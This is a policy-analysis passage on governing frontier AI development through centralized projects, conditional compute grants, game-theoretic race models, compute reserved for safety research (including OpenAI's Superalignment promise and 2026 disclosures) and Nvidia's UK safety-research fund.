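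Concentration also gives one organisation a great deal of political power. This is largely missing from the models, which cover the risk of catastrophe and the developers' own payoffs. In Gan's calculation of the companies' joint payoff, the prize has the same value whoever wins it. For citizens, it could matter greatly whether several companies share control of AGI or a single company or government holds it. A sole developer could also become so important to the economy that officials would hesitate to restrain it.

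Relying on a single developer also creates a single point of failure. One mistaken belief about safety would affect the whole effort, and a change of leadership could quickly reverse its policy. If a foreign state stole the project's leading model, the project's own precautions would no longer limit how the model was used. A central project might have better security, though. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that it may be impossible to protect models from determined states without government help.

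### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, without arguing that it should. The government might take control by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to claim enough of the chip supply to prevent anyone else from training a leading model. Lawyers and officials dispute whether this would work, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

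To replace some of the lost outside scrutiny, the project would have its own auditors and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Technical staff could challenge decisions through a formal dissent process, where a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. Staff would also report test results at regular intervals, whenever training compute rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability.

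How often a project reports depends heavily on the increase in compute that triggers a report. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. A project that increased its compute sixteenfold would report four times under OpenAI's rule, twice under Anthropic's and once under Google DeepMind's.

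Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system for sending the president intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

To limit the power of the project's leaders, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what the AI systems could do by themselves. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage. The project would also fund separate teams to pursue different approaches to safety, which would preserve some of the variety that comes from having several developers.

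These safeguards depend on the government restraining a project it may regard as vital to national security. A president could pressure the board, and secrecy could keep outsiders from learning that the project had ignored a warning. The project's purpose matters too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A project with that goal would be very different from the cautious public developer Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, even if the government owned and ran it.

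A government can also run a public project without closing private ones. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is advancing a model similar to the paper's safety-first public project. This approach preserves more outside scrutiny than closing private projects would, and it avoids putting all control in one place. But a cautious project affects the race only if private developers see it as a serious competitor. In Gan's example, where one of three leading companies shows restraint, the danger falls only from 75% to 57%. A public project with far less compute than the leaders would put little pressure on them to change their pace, though it could still develop safety methods for them to use.

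## Safety conditions on funding and compute reserved for safety research

A funder that has chosen which developers to support can still influence how careful they are. It can make its support depend on safe conduct, or reserve compute for safety research, either inside a company or for independent researchers.

### The parts of a safety condition

In a hypothetical example, a government grants a developer 1 million GPU hours in four equal instalments. The government wants the developer to test each model properly before training a stronger one.

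A funding contract has to start with a commitment that someone can check, and a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for that. A better contract would require the developer, before it draws the third instalment, to give outside testers 30 days' access to its current model and to fix every fault they rate as severe.

The developer then has to supply evidence. A cloud company's records show when a training run started and how many processors it used, so they can confirm that the developer waited. An inspector also needs the testers' own report and access to the model to judge whether the tests were any good.

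The developer should neither choose nor pay the inspector. The officials who selected the project are also a poor choice for the role, because a serious breach would make their decision look bad.

The simplest penalty is to withhold the next instalment. A developer can't return computing time it has already used, so a clawback has to be in cash or future hours. Beijing's compute voucher has a cash clawback, but its conditions don't specifically require model testing.

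Inspectors make mistakes, so the developer also needs a way to appeal. A developer that can keep training during the appeal has a reason to prolong it, but if the funder freezes its compute hours, a mistaken finding could delay its work by weeks. The contract could freeze the hours but require a decision within 30 days, and extend the hours' expiry date if the developer wins.

### Why a funder may not carry out its threat

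A funder usually wants the project to succeed, so it is reluctant to punish a breach. Suppose a government has spent 60 on a project, has 40 left to pay, and values the finished project at 100. An inspector finds that the developer skipped its tests, adding 30 of expected harm to outsiders. Even if the government counts all of that harm, finishing is still worth 30 (100 − 40 − 30) and cancelling is worth nothing, so a developer that foresees this can ignore the condition.

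In the earlier example, the fast plan was worth 5.4 more to the developer than the careful plan. If an inspector detects the fast plan 60% of the time and never accuses a careful developer, the grant at stake has to be worth at least the following amounts.

| Chance that the funder enforces the penalty after a breach | Grant needed to offset the fast plan's lead |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 18 |
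| 10% | 90 |

A funder that always takes away 9 has as much influence as one that threatens to take away 90 but does so only one time in ten. A grant that the developer forfeits only after an accident also breaks even at 90. A condition on conduct can work with a much smaller grant because an inspector can detect a breach long before an accident happens.

Small penalties are also easier to enforce. The government would lose far less by suspending the grant until the developer has run its tests than by cancelling the project. A funder could let a separate body decide on penalties, or keep a waiting list so that forfeited compute hours go straight to another team.

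South Korea disqualified Naver Cloud, which shows that a government can enforce a condition against a prominent company. The decision was easier because other teams remained. A government with only one national team would find it much harder to remove that team.

### Rewards and punishments in a race

A funder can also reward a careful developer with extra compute instead of taking compute from a careless one. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a formal model of a technology race. In the model, competing developers reward or punish each other by speeding up or slowing down a competitor, at some loss to themselves. The model is still relevant to funders because they can also change a developer's speed, by adding or withholding compute.

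In the model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a fast one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The fast developer loses everything if a disaster happens. Over time, developers tend to copy the strategies of those that earn more.

With s at 1.5, a fast developer is 50% quicker than a careful one, and the results depend on its risk of disaster:

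- Above about 78% (1 − 1/(3s)), developers learn to be careful without any help.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would all earn more if everyone were careful, but they learn to be fast.
- Below about 33% (1 − 1/s), they earn more as a group by being fast, even after allowing for disasters.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying their opponent's last move. That strategy does not help here because a fast developer wins the prize before retaliation can affect it.

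Han and colleagues then let careful developers slow down a competitor that skips precautions, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. If this slows the punisher and its target by the same amount, x, a long race for a large prize favours the punisher over the fast developer when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

| Cut in the fast developer's speed | Risk above which punishers do better |
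|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Half | 67% |
| Three quarters | 56% |
| Complete stop | 33% |

A punishment that stops both developers therefore works across the whole middle range. Few companies would sacrifice their own progress to punish another developer, but a funder can suspend a developer's compute without slowing itself down. The improvement may not last, because once everyone is careful, developers that never punish do as well as those that do. As developers that never punish become common, fast developers can return.

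Rewards have a similar weakness. A careful developer does best by accepting help from others and giving none, so developers that give rewards stay rare. In the middle range, rewards reduced unsafe development more than punishments did only when they slowed the giver substantially but sped up the recipient much more, as when the giver lost 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gained 3. A public funder could avoid the shortage of givers by paying for the rewards itself.

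Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unclear, because strong punishments can suppress fast development even when the risk is low enough for developers to gain from moving fast. They consider punishments better when the risk is known early to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

This advice may be too lenient for AI, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer. When the risk of disaster is 20%, two fast developers together earn 1.2 times as much per unit of time as two careful ones. But if each disaster also caused outsiders losses worth more than two-thirds of the prize, society would be better off with the careful developers. The range in which punishment is harmful would then be smaller than in the model.

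### Paying inspectors to stay alert

An inspector may also cut corners if thorough work costs more than it earns. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a market of private regulators to the same race. In the model, the government requires every AI company to use one of these regulators and pays each regulator per company it oversees.

Each regulator first chooses to be thorough or lax. In the main example, being thorough costs a regulator 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator catches none. The companies see this choice before deciding whether to take precautions. A flat payment would not encourage thoroughness, since thorough and lax regulators would receive the same amount.

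Bova and colleagues compare two other payments, each worth 1.2. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Their "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct the regulator missed. The table shows each regulator's average gain.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Withdrawable payment, thorough | Withdrawable payment, lax |
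|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because regulators earn it only when they catch someone. If thorough inspections frighten companies into being careful, regulators catch nobody and can't recover the cost of their work. They then become lax, and the companies stop taking precautions. The withdrawable payment in the first row makes thorough inspection worthwhile because it also pays regulators for deterring unsafe conduct.

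The other two rows show its limits. When every company is careful, a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one, so standards can slip and unsafe conduct can return. When every company is unsafe, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 for a regulator to gain from being thorough. A payment that large would also encourage strict regulation where the risk is low, which reduces welfare in this model.

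The main practical difficulty is that the government has to discover the breaches the regulator missed, which the figures in the table assume it always does. If it found only one missed breach in ten, a regulator overseeing companies that respond to inspection would need a payment of more than 10, instead of more than 1, to benefit from being thorough. A funder that hires inspectors would therefore need to repeat some inspections itself and protect whistleblowers.

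Both studies use formal models and include no observations of real developers or regulators. Both assume that companies learn by copying successful competitors, though Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead more than this assumption implies.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A company or government can reserve compute for safety instead of setting conditions on conduct. The best-known example is from July 2023, when OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

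In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had about 25 people left. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources who said that the team never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

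The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra capacity, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Five of the sources said access worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute since it began.

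Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reports that the team received around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so even this percentage may overstate what the team received.

The wording of the promise makes it hard to say exactly what OpenAI owed. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would receive 20% each year, 5% each year, or a little at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The percentage also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The table shows what each reading would mean if the company's total compute had started at 100 and doubled every year (an invented growth rate).

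| Reading of the promise | Share of total compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units a year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units a year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The reported 1–2% would have broken the promise under the first two readings but not the third. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company might also have counted toward the promise. These ambiguities weaken the claim that OpenAI broke its promise, but not the evidence that the team lacked compute. They also left the team with no clear figure to cite when managers turned down its requests.

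The third reading is also the worst for safety if the findings of early research remain useful later. In Gan's model of how a company divides its compute, a plan that takes compute for safety from the share serving customers, and uses more of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the plan lowers it to 14%.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

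Anthropic has since published a figure for safety work it has already done. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow, along with how much AI research Claude performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

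Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of AI research compute covers July 13–20, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of research compute in the same week. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead writes that 6–12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring. She may have combined two separate figures, since Gan also gives safety's share as 6%.

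The figure is a share of research compute, so safety research's share of Anthropic's total compute is lower. In the first half of 2026, at most 73% of the company's compute spending went to research. If the July week was typical, safety research took no more than about 4% of the total.

Figures from a single week can also be misleading. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of research compute and a large training run then doubles the total to 200, safety's share falls to 3% even though safety researchers still have 6 units. A company that chose which week to report could show a higher share by picking one between training runs. An average over a year would be much harder to manipulate.

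OpenAI's figure from August 2026 instead measures the extra compute that the company needs for its new monitoring, about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the 20% is on top of the work being monitored, monitoring takes about 17% of the combined total (20 out of 120).

A rule that counted both monitoring and safety research towards one safety quota would let a company meet the quota with monitoring alone, even if it cut its research. Monitoring can catch a model's misconduct today, and its cost rises as the company uses more AI, whereas research can produce methods that make later models safer.

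### When one experiment has two purposes

An auditor can count GPU hours much more easily than determine whether they were used for safety research. For example, OpenAI planned for its Superalignment team to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Such a system could probably also help design more capable models, so its training could count as either safety or capability research.

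Suppose a company uses 4% of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 86% on work that only improves capability and 10% on work that improves both. It could truthfully report any safety share from 4% to 14%. If a government required companies to spend 10% of their research compute on safety, this company could comply by relabelling existing experiments, much as a developer could relabel research to claim a safety tax credit.

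An auditor could count half of each experiment that has two purposes, which would give a share of 9%. This would make companies' figures easier to compare, but the choice of one half is arbitrary. The auditor could also ask whether the company would have run the experiment if it had no safety benefit. That is closer to what a funder wants to know, but nobody can observe the answer.

Whether a government should fix a quota early depends partly on how much safety research also advances capability. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In Gan's model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. A quota filled with experiments that serve both purposes could therefore bring dangerous systems sooner.

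*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for checking how companies use compute. Each company would log every job with its GPU hours, chip type, user, model, data and kind of work. Auditors would use the logs to sort jobs into capability research and everything else, then publish the totals. In one example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%.

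Dean and Larsen think that companies could defeat the basic version of this system, for instance by exploiting gaps in the logs. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If this means six percentage points, the system could confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but not a safety share of 6%, because the error would be as large as the share.

A limit on capability research is therefore easier to verify than a minimum for safety research, and it removes the reward for relabelling a small amount of work. Gan's racing model suggests that such a limit may also do more good.

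### Compute for independent researchers

Compute can also go to safety researchers outside AI companies. The largest recent British example dates from October 14, 2026 (CNA, *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*). NVIDIA announced that it will provide $50 million of computing time a year for five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Most of the computing time will go to the wider British research community. A smaller part will support Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Researchers will access it through Nvidia's British cloud partners. Nvidia has not yet chosen these partners or agreed the terms.

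How much research this will support depends on the price of a GPU hour. At about $7, the price implied by the South Korean government's estimate, $50 million buys about 7 million hours a year. At $2, it buys 25 million. The UK's Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million hours a year, so the gift could equal between a seventh and half of its capacity, ignoring differences between chips. A pledge in GPU hours on a named type of chip would be easier to check than one in dollars.

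The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs a separate alignment grant programme called the Alignment Project. The fund was worth £15 million when the government announced it in July 2025, and it offered up to £1 million per project. Researchers could also receive cloud computing from Amazon, and Anthropic was among the partners. Safety research needs both computing time and people to design the tests and study the results. Unlike Nvidia's computing time, the grants can pay those people's salaries.

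### Whether a supplier's gift affects independence

Nvidia sells chips for both capability and safety research, so it gains if safety research makes customers more willing to use AI agents. It would lose sales if researchers persuaded governments to slow AI development or restrict chips. A researcher who depends on a gift from Nvidia may hesitate to study those policies.

The choice of tools could also influence the research. Nvidia expects some projects to use its OpenShell software, which is meant to run AI agents securely, and a related design called Sentry. Researchers may find faults in these products, and others can inspect the software. But time spent improving Nvidia's tools leaves less for competing approaches, some of which might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

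Some of the supported work may not be mainly about safety. SOFAIR is exploring new AI architectures and cheaper ways to build AI, and BOLD works on systems that keep learning while operating alongside people. Nvidia has promised to reserve the compute for safety and security research, but someone will have to decide which of the laboratories' experiments qualify.

Nvidia also has large commercial interests in Britain. In September 2025, the company and its partners announced up to £11 billion of investment in British data centres with as many as 120,000 Nvidia processors (NVIDIA, 2025). The UK government was already helping Nvidia to work with leading universities under an agreement on telecoms technology (UK government, 2025). Nvidia's partners use its chips, so part of the gift will support its customers.

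None of this shows that the gift has biased any research, since Nvidia announced it only recently. The risk depends mostly on terms that Nvidia and its partners have not yet published. The gift would be safer if an independent panel chose the projects, researchers could publish without Nvidia's approval, and Nvidia could not withdraw support over results it disliked. Paying the full $250 million into a trust at the start would protect researchers even better. Researchers could also use other suppliers' chips if Nvidia paid in cash.

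### Comparing the three tools

| Tool | What an outsider can check | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Quota inside a company | GPU hours, chip types and dates, but purpose only by examining individual jobs | Relabel work, give safety teams old chips or report an unusual week |
| Conditional grant | Whether the developer completed a specific step before the next instalment | Do risky work on private chips or rely on the funder's leniency |
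| Independent fund | How much it received, who got it and what they published | Delay payments, steer research towards safe topics or deny researchers access to models |

A conditional grant is the easiest of the three to enforce if the commitment is clear, but it has little influence over the richest developers. The largest award from the UK's Sovereign AI fund, 1 million GPU hours, would cost about $7 million at the South Korean price. Anthropic spent more than 1,000 times as much on compute and infrastructure in six months. The threat of losing such a grant would therefore hardly affect Anthropic, but it could be decisive for a start-up or a national team.

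A quota could cover the leading developers, but only if a law required it or they all agreed to it. Under a voluntary quota, managers can take the compute back when they need it for something else, which is the problem the Superalignment team faced. A company could make this harder by giving the safety team control of specific processors for a fixed period and publicly reporting any transfer of them.

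An independent fund avoids much of the argument about purpose if it supports people who have no product to sell. But its researchers often need access to models that only the developers have. A government could require developers to give that access as a condition of its compute grants, and the researchers could report whether they received it.
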